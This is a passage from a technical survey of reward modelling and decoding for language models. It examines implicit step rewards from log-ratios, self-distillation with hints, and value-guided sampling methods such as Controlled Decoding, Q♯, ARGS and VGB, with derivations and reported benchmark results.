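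Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost. (They are not the group behind TBRM.) They train an outcome reward model whose score is β times the log-ratio of the whole response, then use the part of the log-ratio that belongs to each step as that step's reward. Their justification is that the log-ratios of the first t steps satisfy

Σ_{i≤t} β log(π_θ(y_i|s_i) / π_ref(y_i|s_i)) = β log E_ref[exp(r_θ(y)/β) | y_1, …, y_t]

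where y_i is step i and r_θ is the model's own score for the finished response. This is correct, but it is true of any model, even one with random weights, because the ratio π_θ/π_ref always averages 1 over the reference's continuations. Both of the policies that fitted the comparison of AC with BD satisfy it. The equation relates the step scores to the reward that the model has learned, and says nothing about how well that reward tracks correctness at intermediate steps.

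Yuan and colleagues also prove that the right-hand side lies between the average and the maximum of r_θ over the reference's continuations. They argue that this should make it more accurate than sampling methods, which they say tend to underestimate or overestimate a step's value. However, the result bounds the model's learned reward, and a number between two flawed estimates isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either.

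Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems, and Yuan and colleagues marked the solutions as right or wrong. They then trained the same model on them with β = 0.05, separately using DPO, two other preference losses (KTO and NCA), and cross-entropy on the right/wrong labels. Each resulting scorer rated solutions by their lowest-scoring step and picked one out of 4, 16 or 64 from each of three generators: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives each scorer's average accuracy over these nine settings on MATH-500, and its accuracy when it solved the problems itself.

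| Scorer | Accuracy of chosen solutions | Scorer's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained, likelihood only | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% | – |

Without any selection, the generators averaged 39.1%. DPO therefore gave a useful scorer for choosing among solutions, and it beat Math-Shepherd. The cross-entropy version needed about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd for data collection and training.

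It is much weaker evidence about credit. The optimal policy for a reward on correct answers can only make correct answers more likely than they were under the reference. DPO instead lowered the model's own accuracy from 45.2% to 25.8%, so the best scorer was far from the optimum at which its log-ratios would be soft advantages. Scoring with the tuned model's probabilities alone, without the reference, also caused little or no loss of accuracy, and even the untrained model's likelihood gave more than half of the gain over no selection. Because the test gives nearly the same result without the reference, it cannot confirm an identity about log-ratios.

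The test also doesn't check whether the lowest-scoring step contains the mistake. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels left the average almost unchanged, at 50.1%. An improvement could have suggested that the model had lacked information about steps. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that a better training algorithm might have used them more effectively.

A model can also learn to judge steps from outcome labels without using log-ratios, so success with outcome labels alone is not specific to the KL-regularised decomposition. *FreePRM* (2025) first labels every step as correct or incorrect according to whether the whole solution is correct. Since many of these labels are wrong, it gives the classifier an extra "buffer" probability to absorb the noise. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, this reached an F1 score of 53.0%,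 against 28.9% for a baseline trained on full step labels.

### Synonyms with opposite scores

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that a language model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so having to learn both does not explain in general why it makes a poor reward model. Suppose every correct answer has a log-ratio 2 higher than every wrong one. This requires the total probability of correct answers to rise by at most a factor of e², about 7.4. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the tuned model can recognise every correct answer while writing one only about seven times in a billion.

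The paper confirms this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Pythia-1B learned to rank valid cycles above invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, but it generated no valid cycles. An explicit reward model ranked them with 98.0% accuracy.

The paper traces the weakness to how training on one word affects other words. It analyses a simplified case in which responses are one token long and training changes only the last layer, which converts the network's internal representation into logits. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the softmax normaliser cancels and each update changes the logits of only those two tokens. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" therefore teaches it nothing about "Sure" and "Nope". The paper proves that a model trained this way ranks pairs of unseen tokens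 at chance, however long training continues. An explicit reward model learns one direction in the representation space, so "Sure" gets a high score if its representation resembles that of "Yes".

A synonym's log-ratio can even have the wrong sign. "Yes" and "Sure" share the same total probability, so once "Yes" is likelier than "No", further training lowers the probability of "Sure". For longer responses, the paper derives a sum over pairs of positions. When a model learns to prefer one response, pairs with matching tokens in similar contexts raise the reward of another response, while pairs with different tokens that could plausibly replace each other tend to lower it.

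To test this, the researchers trained four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, where guessing would score 50%. All the weights were trainable, so the failure does not depend on the simplified theory.

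If the reward depends only on meaning, "Yes" and "Sure" have the same soft advantage, and the optimal policy raises both their probabilities by the same factor. The paraphrase result departs from this optimum because the training data covered only a few wordings.

Results were milder with ordinary preference data. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. The implicit versions usually did worse than the explicit ones on new chat responses and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. All of these tests rank whole responses, so they do not show where in a response the errors lie. But a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so if the sum is systematically wrong, some of the tokens' scores must be too.

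Some methods estimate token importance from signals other than log-ratios. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the reference model to judge which of two responses is better and record the attention from its one-token verdict to each response token. They then multiply the log-ratios in the DPO loss by these attention weights. The method beat SimPO, a strong DPO variant, by up to 4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The most heavily weighted tokens included "True", "No" and "doesn".

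DPO gives every token's log-ratio the same weight in the loss, but the log-ratios can differ, and at the optimum their differences assign credit among the tokens. Huang and colleagues overlook this when they motivate their attention weights by saying that DPO treats all tokens as equally important. With attention weights, an exact fit makes the weighted sum of the log-ratios match the reward up to a constant, so the plain log-ratios are no longer soft advantages.

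### A teacher's log-ratio as a token score

The log-ratio can also come from two models that nobody trained on the reward in question. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher assigns probabilities to the same tokens. Each token's score is

d(s, a) = log q(a|s) − log π_old(a|s)

where q is the teacher and π_old is the student at the time of writing. If the student is the reference and the teacher is the optimal policy for some reward, this is the soft advantage divided by β. Imitating that teacher would also solve the original problem, since the objective J is a constant minus β times the student's KL divergence from the optimum. Other teachers pull the student towards whatever they themselves prefer.

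In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a reference solution or feedback on the student's attempt. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask when the resulting score measures a token's contribution to success. They also study a two-sided version, which compares the model's probabilities after helpful feedback with those after misleading feedback.

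There is one case where the two-sided score clearly works. Let q_1(a|s) be the probability that the student chose a, given that its response turned out to be correct, and q_0(a|s) the same given that it turned out wrong. Bayes' rule gives

log(q_1(a|s) / q_0(a|s)) = logit P(correct | s, a) − logit P(correct | s)

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). Since the logit increases with p, this hindsight score ranks tokens by the success rate that follows them. If the student succeeds half the time from a prefix and token a raises this to 90%, the score is 2.20. The one-sided version, log(q_1/π_old), is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. It is also the log-ratio of the optimal policy in the limit of small β, as shown earlier for rewards of 0 and 1.

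Ranking tokens correctly is not enough to replace the action value in training. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a score values every small shift of probability in proportion to its effect on success only if

d(s, a) = ω_0(s) + ω_1(s) · Q^π(s, a), with ω_1(s) > 0

The offset ω_0 and the scale ω_1 may depend on the prefix but not on the token. The hindsight score generally fails this stricter test. Suppose three tokens lead to success rates of 50%, 90% and 99%. The step from 90% to 99% is 2.40 on the logit scale, which is larger than the 2.20 step from 50% to 90%, even though the success rate rises by only 9 percentage points in the first case and by 40 in the second.

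Conditioning on a written hint also differs from conditioning on success. Two pieces of feedback labelled "helpful" and "misleading" may differ in length, format or the numbers they reveal, and all of these differences affect the model's probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues point out another problem when each response has its own feedback. Even if the hinted model were optimal for some reward, its log-ratios would sum to that reward divided by β, minus a normaliser that depends on the feedback, so comparing responses to the same prompt would no longer cancel the normaliser.

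### Hints that failed and hints that worked

Nguyen and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025. A separate model, gpt-5.6-luna, read each attempt, the reference solution and the verdict, then wrote helpful feedback and plausible but wrong feedback. They averaged the two-sided token scores over each attempt and measured how often a correct attempt had a higher average than a wrong one. This rate, the AUC, was 0.505, and 0.474 after adjusting for response length, where 0.5 is chance. A model acting as a judge picked the better solution about 94% of the time from the same inputs, so the inputs did contain the information needed to tell the solutions apart.

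They then added the score to training in five ways. Some variants clipped extreme scores or reduced them where the model was confident, and two added a correction for drifting from a reference model.

| Training signal | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 64.2% |
| Outcome plus score, reduced where the model is confident | 33.9% |
| Outcome plus score, reduced and clipped | 30.0% |
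| Outcome plus score, clipped | 27.5% |
| Outcome plus score, partial KL correction | 25.0% |
| Outcome plus score, full KL correction | 24.2% |

The confidence intervals for the differences are all well below zero, but they reflect variation between problems, not between repeated training runs. Such a large loss would be hard to explain if the score were only noise, so the score probably pushed the models consistently towards something other than correct answers. The helpful feedback often included formatting advice, and the models trained with the score did produce complete, boxed answers more often than the GRPO model.

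Two of the paper's arguments are less convincing than these results. First, Nguyen and colleagues say that the one-sided score points in the wrong direction for correct attempts, where it averaged −0.033, compared with −0.050 for wrong ones. But the average log-ratio over the student's own choices is negative whenever the hint changes the model's probabilities at all, as it is for the reference's own responses in DPO. Only the gap of 0.017 between the two groups bears on correctness.

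The second argument, that a chance-level AUC proves the token scores wrong, assumes that accurate credit must add up to a correct ranking of responses. This is true of exact advantages, whose sum is the reward minus the starting value, but not of scores that only rank the tokens correctly at each prefix. Suppose the first token of one response raises the success rate from 50% to 60% and the second makes the answer wrong, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.6. In another response, the first token lowers the rate from 50% to 40% and the second makes the answer correct, so the advantages are −0.1 and +0.6. If the scores exaggerate first tokens tenfold, the wrong response totals +0.4 and the correct one −0.4. A poor AUC is therefore a sensible warning, but the highest-scoring token can still be the right one at every prefix.

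Part of the problem might have been that the feedback described the same attempt it was used to score, and an attempt can match a description of itself whether it is right or wrong. In a separate comparison, however, using feedback from another attempt at the same problem did not produce a dependable score. It gave an AUC of 0.512 in one version and 0.416 in another, compared with 0.588 for feedback written from the same attempt. The 0.416 figure rose to 0.587 when the comparison was limited to attempts at the same problem.

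The results were very different on a biology task from the SciKnowEval benchmark, where Qwen3-8B was its own teacher and the only hint was the correct answer. The table shows its accuracy on 50 held-out questions, averaged over eight attempts per question.

| Mode | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after 100 steps | AUC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.924 |
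| With reasoning | 26.3% | 54.3% | 0.813 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the AUC is a practical check to run before training. That seems reasonable, but the two experiments differ in model, subject, hint and training method, so they don't isolate the AUC as the cause of the different results. A high AUC also doesn't show that the score identified the decisive step. A teacher with access to the answer will give a higher probability to the tokens that state it, which could separate right from wrong responses without any information about the reasoning. The AUC was lower among responses to the same problem, at 0.833 and 0.709.

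Other work from 2026, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, is also divided. Harne and colleagues found that the hinted teacher followed the reference solution more closely than it tracked correctness, and that much of its signal fell on punctuation and common words. Ichihara and colleagues replaced the hint with a worked solution to a different problem and kept much of the benefit of self-distillation, even when that solution was deliberately corrupted. That remaining gain can't have come from credit for the steps that solved the original problem. Kaur and colleagues reported that hinted teachers can suppress exploratory tokens where the reasoning is uncertain.

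Several variants improved results, often by keeping the verified outcome as the main signal. OPPO accumulates log-ratios into a running estimate of the chance of success and ties it to the GRPO advantage. SC-GRPO uses the difference between the hinted and unhinted predictions only to weight each token's share of that advantage. Purified OPSD subtracts the predictions of a teacher that sees the reference solution without the question. β-OPSD credits each token with the scores of the tokens after it, which restores the whole-response gradient that per-token updates miss.

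Nguyen and colleagues show that weighting the outcome advantage can change the average update, even when the weights are positive and average 1, which preserves the advantage's sign and total. In their example, two independent tokens contribute equally to the reward and have separate parameters. Equal weights give each token an average update of 1/8. Weights of 1.9 and 0.1 give updates of about 0.24 and 0.01, so the second token's parameters barely change despite its equal contribution.

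## Steering a base model with a learned value

One can also sample from the optimal policy without training the language model. At each step, the sampler multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(V*(s')/β), where s' is the prefix the token leads to, and renormalises. As shown earlier, this gives the tilted distribution. Since the model's weights don't change, the same model can be used with several rewards and values of β.

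Choosing tokens with a learned value can take far less computation than sampling whole responses and discarding most of them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. The number of whole responses needed grows with the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), while the computation needed to choose each token depends only on the largest such ratio for a single token. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 positions, the ratio is 2^100 for the response and 2 for each token.

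In practice, however, a second network has to learn the soft values, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it has to score 100,000 prefixes at every step.

### Controlled Decoding

Controlled Decoding, from 2023, is an early method of this kind. Its network, the prefix scorer, estimates the average reward under the base model instead of the soft value, but the practical problems are the same for both. Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE, which they adapt from a 2021 method, samples responses from the base model and trains the score of every prefix to predict the final reward. CD-Q trains the score of a prefix towards the average score of its one-token extensions:

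target(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) V(s')

CD-Q uses the reward only at the end of a response. Before that, its training target is the average of the scorer's values over possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so it can learn from responses that another model wrote. Replacing this average with β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s')/β) would train the scorer on the soft value.

The scorer can then guide generation token by token, as described above, or in blocks. In blockwise decoding, the base model writes K candidate continuations of M tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest score, and the model continues from there in the same way. Best-of-K sampling is similar, but it generates K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With blockwise decoding, the user can start reading after the first block.

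Choosing the best of K candidates adds at most log K − (K − 1)/K to the KL divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues multiply this by the number of blocks to bound the KL of blockwise decoding. The bound is 2.93 for choosing among 50 complete responses. With K = 6, it is 0.96 per block, so three blocks give about the same total.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small model even then. The first experiment used the logarithm of the response's length as the reward, which makes success easy to measure. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched the length and KL of best-of-50. Token-by-token steering also gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than DPO.

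With a reward for helpful and harmless dialogue, token-by-token steering improved little on the trained baselines. Blockwise decoding helped substantially but did not match best-of-K. On held-out pairs of responses, the two versions of the scorer matched people's preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. A noisy scorer probably does more harm when the program compares single tokens, because one token usually changes the expected reward by less than a whole block does. The trade-off generally got worse as the blocks got shorter, which is consistent with this explanation.

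A scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS also worked, without retraining, on two other PaLM 2 models, where blockwise CD-Q performed on par with best-of-K. The theory does not guarantee this, because the value of a prefix depends on which model completes it. Developers can also combine scorers during generation. Adding a length penalty stopped the dialogue responses from growing longer but somewhat reduced their helpfulness and harmlessness.

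### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

Q♯ estimates the soft value itself, from the predicted distribution of rewards under the reference model. For rewards with many levels, Zhou and colleagues divide the range into bins and train the network to give a high probability to the bin that contains the observed reward. If bin i has reward z_i and probability p_i, then

V*(s) = β log Σ_i p_i exp(z_i/β)

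After A in the toy problem, the network should assign probability 1/2 to a reward of 0 and 1/2 to a reward of 2. The formula then gives the soft value for any β.

A scorer trained only on the base model's text may be inaccurate on the steered model's text, which can be quite different. Q♯ therefore collects data in rounds. The current steered model writes a response up to a randomly chosen point, the base model finishes it, and the program records the reward. The beginning of the response is then typical of steered text, while the reward is still a correct sample of what the base model earns from that point, because the base model wrote the rest. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement beyond two rounds.

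The average shortfall of the steered policies provably goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The theorem requires deterministic transitions, a network that can represent the true reward distribution, and a learning procedure whose predictions over all rounds are almost as good as that distribution's. The bound is proportional to the number of possible actions, which for text is the vocabulary size.

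For rewards of 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues give a bound that does not depend on β. It contains the largest value of 1/p over all prefixes that the reference can reach, where p is the chance of success from that prefix. They say the reference must be likely enough to solve the problem, but the bound is infinite if the reference can ever commit to a wrong final answer, because p is then 0. Their general bound stays finite in this case, but it contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

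In the experiments, a value network with 1 billion parameters steered Llama models with 8 billion on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Test and model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, Controlled Decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
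| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but its KL is less than half as large. This fits the earlier comparison for right-or-wrong answers, where tilting by average reward led to a large KL penalty on easy problems. The small accuracy gains are harder to explain. In tests on Q♯ alone, replacing its loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data raised it by about one point on each. Those differences in training could account for most of the accuracy gap.

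The same 1-billion-parameter design raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. For the older Llama 3 70B, the gain was about one percentage point.

Zhou and colleagues also used the network to choose the best of eight complete answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, this raised the unsteered model's accuracy from 43.9% to 54.0%, a much larger gain than steering gave. Choosing among eight steered answers also gave 54.0%. On GSM8K with Llama 3, choosing among eight answers gave 85.9% without steering and 86.0% with it. Steering therefore added almost nothing when the network chose the best of eight answers, although it still helped slightly when the final answer was chosen by a vote weighted by the network.

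### Reward models that have seen only complete responses

ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) applies an existing reward model to unfinished text without further training. For each candidate token, it adds a multiple of the reward model's score for the extended prefix to the token's log-probability, then picks the token with the highest total or samples one.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that steering with prefix scores from a reward model trained only on complete responses has no theoretical basis. The usual training loss compares the scores of complete responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. A reward model could score every unfinished text at 0 and still have the lowest possible loss, in which case steering would change only the last token. With the same loss, it could score A at 5 and B at 0 in the toy problem,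 and steering would then send nearly every response through A.

A real network scores prefixes by generalising from complete responses, and these scores may be informative. But even a sensible score can measure how good a prefix is as a finished response, rather than how promising it is as the start of one. For example, half a proof deserves a low score as a response, even though it may be an excellent prefix.

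Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a preference pair at the same length and label the prefix of the preferred response as preferred. They claim that, with unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second. This can't hold exactly in general. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 2, another always to 1, and a third to 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average preference probabilities then imply score differences of 1 between the first and second, 0 between the second and third, and 0.80 between the first and third, which no three scores can satisfy.

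Even where the claim holds, the score is not a soft value. In the toy problem, with pairs sampled from the reference, responses through A beat responses through B half the time, so A and B get equal scores and the probability of A as the first token stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.607. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their policy differs from the optimum for complete responses, and call this a necessary trade-off because summing over all continuations is infeasible. Q♯ shows that one can estimate the right sum from samples.

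The practical gains were uneven. When both methods always picked the top-scoring token, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57 on summaries by GPT2-large, and the prefix-trained model reached 2.06. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, the two tied at −0.97. Sampling raised the prefix-trained model's average to 2.36 on summaries and −0.88 on dialogue. Each average covers only 100 responses and has a standard error of about 0.2.

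In 2026, Hu and colleagues applied ARGS to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and found that it reduced a reward model's average score for helpful responses from 1.81 to −9.57. A value model trained to predict the final reward from every prefix instead raised the score to 3.13. One trained with their own loss, which constrains only the average of these predictions, raised it to 5.53.

The paper attributes the advantage of its loss to better credit assignment, and tests this by inserting a nonsense phrase into a response. The model gave low scores to the nonsense and higher scores to the text around it. But a true prefix value should stay low after the nonsense, since every later prefix still contains it. The test therefore shows that the network detects locally bad text, which may well be useful for steering, but not that it has learned the value of a prefix.

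### How small errors add up

Suppose a learned value V̂ is close to V* everywhere, and let e(s) = (V̂(s) − V*(s))/β be its error, which always lies between −ε and ε. Steering with V̂ gives

π̂(a|s) = π*(a|s) · exp(e(s')) / E_{a∼π*}[exp(e(s'))]

The numerator and the denominator can each be wrong by a factor of exp(ε), so the probability of one token can be wrong by a factor of exp(2ε), and that of a T-token response by exp(2εT). For ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the response's probability can be wrong by a factor of about 485 million.

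Few responses reach the worst case, because errors in different directions partly cancel. The KL bound from the discussion of energy-based models, Tε²/2, is small for these numbers but reaches 5 at ε = 0.1. Serious damage can therefore begin when ε is somewhat larger than 1/√T, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 tokens and corresponds to a soft-value error of 0.003 at β = 0.1.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with the same dependence on length. The reference model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The optimal policy chooses a and b equally often. If the estimate of exp(V*/β) is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a, the steered model chooses a 52.4% of the time. In 1,000 letters, it writes 524 a's on average instead of 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so its distribution still overlaps considerably with the optimal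 policy's. In 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000 and the standard deviation is only 50, so the two distributions hardly overlap. All the responses are still acceptable, and the error affects only how often each one occurs.

Errors that don't look like noise can also make steering useless. In another of their examples, each response is a string of digits and the reward is the fraction that are 1. With β equal to 1 divided by the length, the optimal policy writes a 1 at each position 73% of the time. Suppose the value network leaves out the last digit of each prefix it scores. Every candidate for the next digit then gets the same score, so the steered model is identical to the reference. Its objective value is 0.5 at any length, while the optimum is 0.62.

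Errors don't accumulate along a response if V̂ is the exact soft value for a slightly different reward, because the intermediate values still cancel. The response's probability is then wrong by a factor of at most exp(2ε), whatever its length. Values implied by the log-ratios of a tuned model always have this property, while a separately trained network generally doesn't. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that implicit values steer individual tokens better. But *Merge and Guide* often found the opposite, so the property does not make up for a poorly trained model.

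### Deleting tokens

In the example of the late value network, the scores reveal a bad digit only after the model has written the next one. A program that can go back could use this information. VGB, a sampler by Rohatgi and colleagues, goes back by sometimes deleting the last token.

Let W(s) = exp(V̂(s)/β). At each step, VGB stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses among the following moves in proportion to their weights:

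- **Append token a:** π_ref(a|s) · W(s')
- **Delete the last token:** W(s)

With exact values, the weights for appending add up to W(s), so VGB is equally likely to append or delete at any unfinished prefix after the first token. If the possible continuations look worse than the estimate for the prefix, VGB deletes more often than it appends.

A short proof shows that this corrects errors. A link joins each prefix to each of its one-token extensions, and the link's weight is the reference probability of the whole extended prefix times the W of that extended prefix. VGB follows links in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, because it can't be extended. If VGB uses the true reward there, that link's weight is π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β), so VGB visits complete responses in exactly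 the right proportions, even though W is wrong for unfinished ones.

Suppose that in the toy problem, with β = 1, the estimate W is 3 after both A and B, while the true values are 4.195 after A and 2.718 after B. Ordinary steering then chooses A half the time. VGB deletes the token in 42% of its moves from A and 52% of its moves from B, because the continuations of A are better than estimated and those of B are worse. Over a long run, 60.7% of the complete responses begin with A, which is the correct proportion.

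Errors in W affect the running time. If every W is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the required number of steps grows with T² · (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may also stop on an unfinished response, which raises the total to about T³, although a modified version brings this back to T². For a 1,000-token response, T² is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation.

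Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse the case where the values are accurate only on average over the optimal policy's text and the true reward is unavailable. The guarantee is then much weaker. For most of the optimal policy's typical responses, VGB's probability is lower than the optimal policy's by at most a factor that grows with T, and the number of steps grows with T⁵.

The experiments stopped VGB at the first complete response to save time, which gives up the exact guarantee. In the toy example above, 55% of first responses begin with A, so stopping early achieves only about half of the correction. VGB still stayed closer to the target distribution than ordinary steering on the task with three letters and a trained value network, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with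 VGB and 92.2 with ordinary steering. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests.

VGB can be useful even without a trained value. To generate a sentence without the letter "e", the usual approach forbids every token that contains it, which can leave the model mid-phrase with no good continuation. Rohatgi and colleagues instead gave each valid prefix a value that depended only on how many tokens remained. With Qwen2.5-0.5B and sentences of 32 tokens, backtracking produced text that GPT-4o mini rated as more coherent and to which a larger model assigned higher probability. They note that most of VGB's benefits require extra computation.

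### Reweighting several drafts

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, corrects value errors by generating several drafts in parallel. According to Rashid and colleagues, Zhao's group trains a separate function for each prefix length so that the steered model's distribution over prefixes matches the optimal policy's. Zhou and colleagues point out that the ideal function is equivalent to the soft value.

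The learned values steer each draft, and a weight keeps track of their errors. When the program adds a token at prefix s, it multiplies the draft's weight by

Σ_a π_ref(a|s) W(s') / W(s)

With exact values, this ratio is always 1. With inexact values, it is above 1 where the continuations are better than the estimate for s. The program periodically resamples the drafts in proportion to their weights, copying good drafts and dropping poor ones. At the end of a response, the true reward replaces the estimate.

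With W = 3 after both A and B, half the drafts begin with A. The next step multiplies their weights by 4.195/3 = 1.398 and the weights of the drafts beginning with B by 2.718/3 = 0.906. A's share of the total weight becomes 1.398/(1.398 + 0.906) = 0.607, which is correct. Multiplying the average ratio by 3 also gives an estimate of the normaliser Z(x), 1.152 × 3 = 3.456. Rashid and colleagues report that estimating this normaliser was a main concern of Zhao and colleagues' work.

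These proportions hold exactly only with many drafts. With one draft there is nothing to compare, so the method reduces to ordinary steering. Zhou and colleagues left weights out of Q♯ because they increase the variance. Resampling may also remove every draft with a good opening before the opening's value becomes apparent. VGB can return to such an opening, but it has to write and delete one token at a time, whereas the drafts can run in parallel.

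### Fewer candidates and fewer positions

Even plain steering takes a lot of compute if a network has to process every candidate separately. The network can instead output a value for every token in the vocabulary at once. Zhou and colleagues tried this and lost about one point of accuracy compared with a network that processes each candidate separately. Most methods score only the k most likely next tokens, so the steered model can never produce any other token.

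Rashid and colleagues use k = 10 and estimate that scoring the candidates adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B, which is much larger than the reward model. Best-of-10 adds 9 times in both cases. Their estimate counts the work of processing just one token per candidate, which is reasonable for a network that can reuse its calculations for the prefix. But their reward model, DeBERTa, processes text in both directions, so a new token changes its representation of all the earlier ones. It would have to process the whole prefix again for each candidate, which would take much more computation than they estimate for long responses.

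Hu and colleagues reduce the computation further by steering only at some positions. Their method computes the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution and uses the value network only when the entropy exceeds a threshold. At other positions, the base model chooses the token without the value network. They also tried steering at random positions, only at the beginning of a response, and at positions chosen using the model's attention patterns. Entropy worked best overall. Steering only the beginning was competitive for refusing harmful requests but not for general helpfulness.

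The loss at confident positions should be small. If the reference gives one token a probability of 0.999, an alternative needs a soft value about 6.9β higher to become equally likely. But a model can be confident and wrong, and Hu and colleagues list this among the limitations.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests, general instructions and questions that invite common misconceptions. The best results nearly always came from steering 20–80% of tokens. Steering about 20% usually matched best-of-8 at roughly a quarter of the computational overhead. The best threshold was similar across models and tasks, but harmful requests led to more steering because the models were less certain how to respond to them. With 20–40% of tokens steered, base versions of Qwen3 matched or exceeded the official instruction-tuned versions on most of the benchmarks.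 The Llama 3 base models did so only on safety, and Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the base models' less fluent text.

The comparison with instruction-tuned models is somewhat biased towards steering. The reward model that scored these tests came from the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training rewards, and the official models had not been trained to score well on it. Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge in some settings and found the same relative trends among dense steering, sparse steering and search.

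With exact soft values, steering every token is optimal, so skipping some positions could save computation but not improve the objective. If steering more tokens makes responses worse, the value network is probably unreliable at many of the extra positions, or the steering is too strong. Hu and colleagues' results fit both explanations. When they steered every token, increasing the strength sometimes reduced the reward considerably, while sparse steering tolerated greater strength.

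## Searching, sharpening and combining tuned models

A model that has reached the KL-regularised optimum does not need a value network to steer it, because its next-token probabilities already reflect the soft values. Sampling from its unaltered probabilities at temperature 1 gives the tilted distribution. Searching for the most likely text, lowering the temperature or mixing in another model all change the target. Some of these targets are optimal for a related objective, but decoding one token at a time usually only approximates them.

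### What a search finds

Rafailov and colleagues consider a search over the next K tokens. It maximises the reward and reference log-probability of those tokens plus the soft value of the prefix where the search stops:

Σ_{t≤K} [r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V*(s_{K+1})

At the optimum, each reward equals β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}). Substituting this cancels the reference terms and every soft value except the first, which leaves

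V*(s_1) + β Σ_{t≤K} log π*(a_t|s_t)

V*(s_1) is the same for every candidate, so the search finds the K-token sequence that is most likely under the optimal policy. (Rafailov and colleagues give this constant a minus sign, which does not affect the search.) A search that uses a reward model, the reference model and a perfect value network therefore finds the same text as a search for the most likely text under the tuned model alone. The result does not cover a search that maximises reward without the reference term.

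The search maximises R(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) over complete responses, so it may not return the response with the highest reward. Suppose one response has reward 3 and reference probability 0.001, and another has reward 2 and reference probability 0.1. At β = 1 their scores are −3.9 and −0.3, so the search returns the second. At β = 0.1 the scores are 2.3 and 1.8, so it returns the first.

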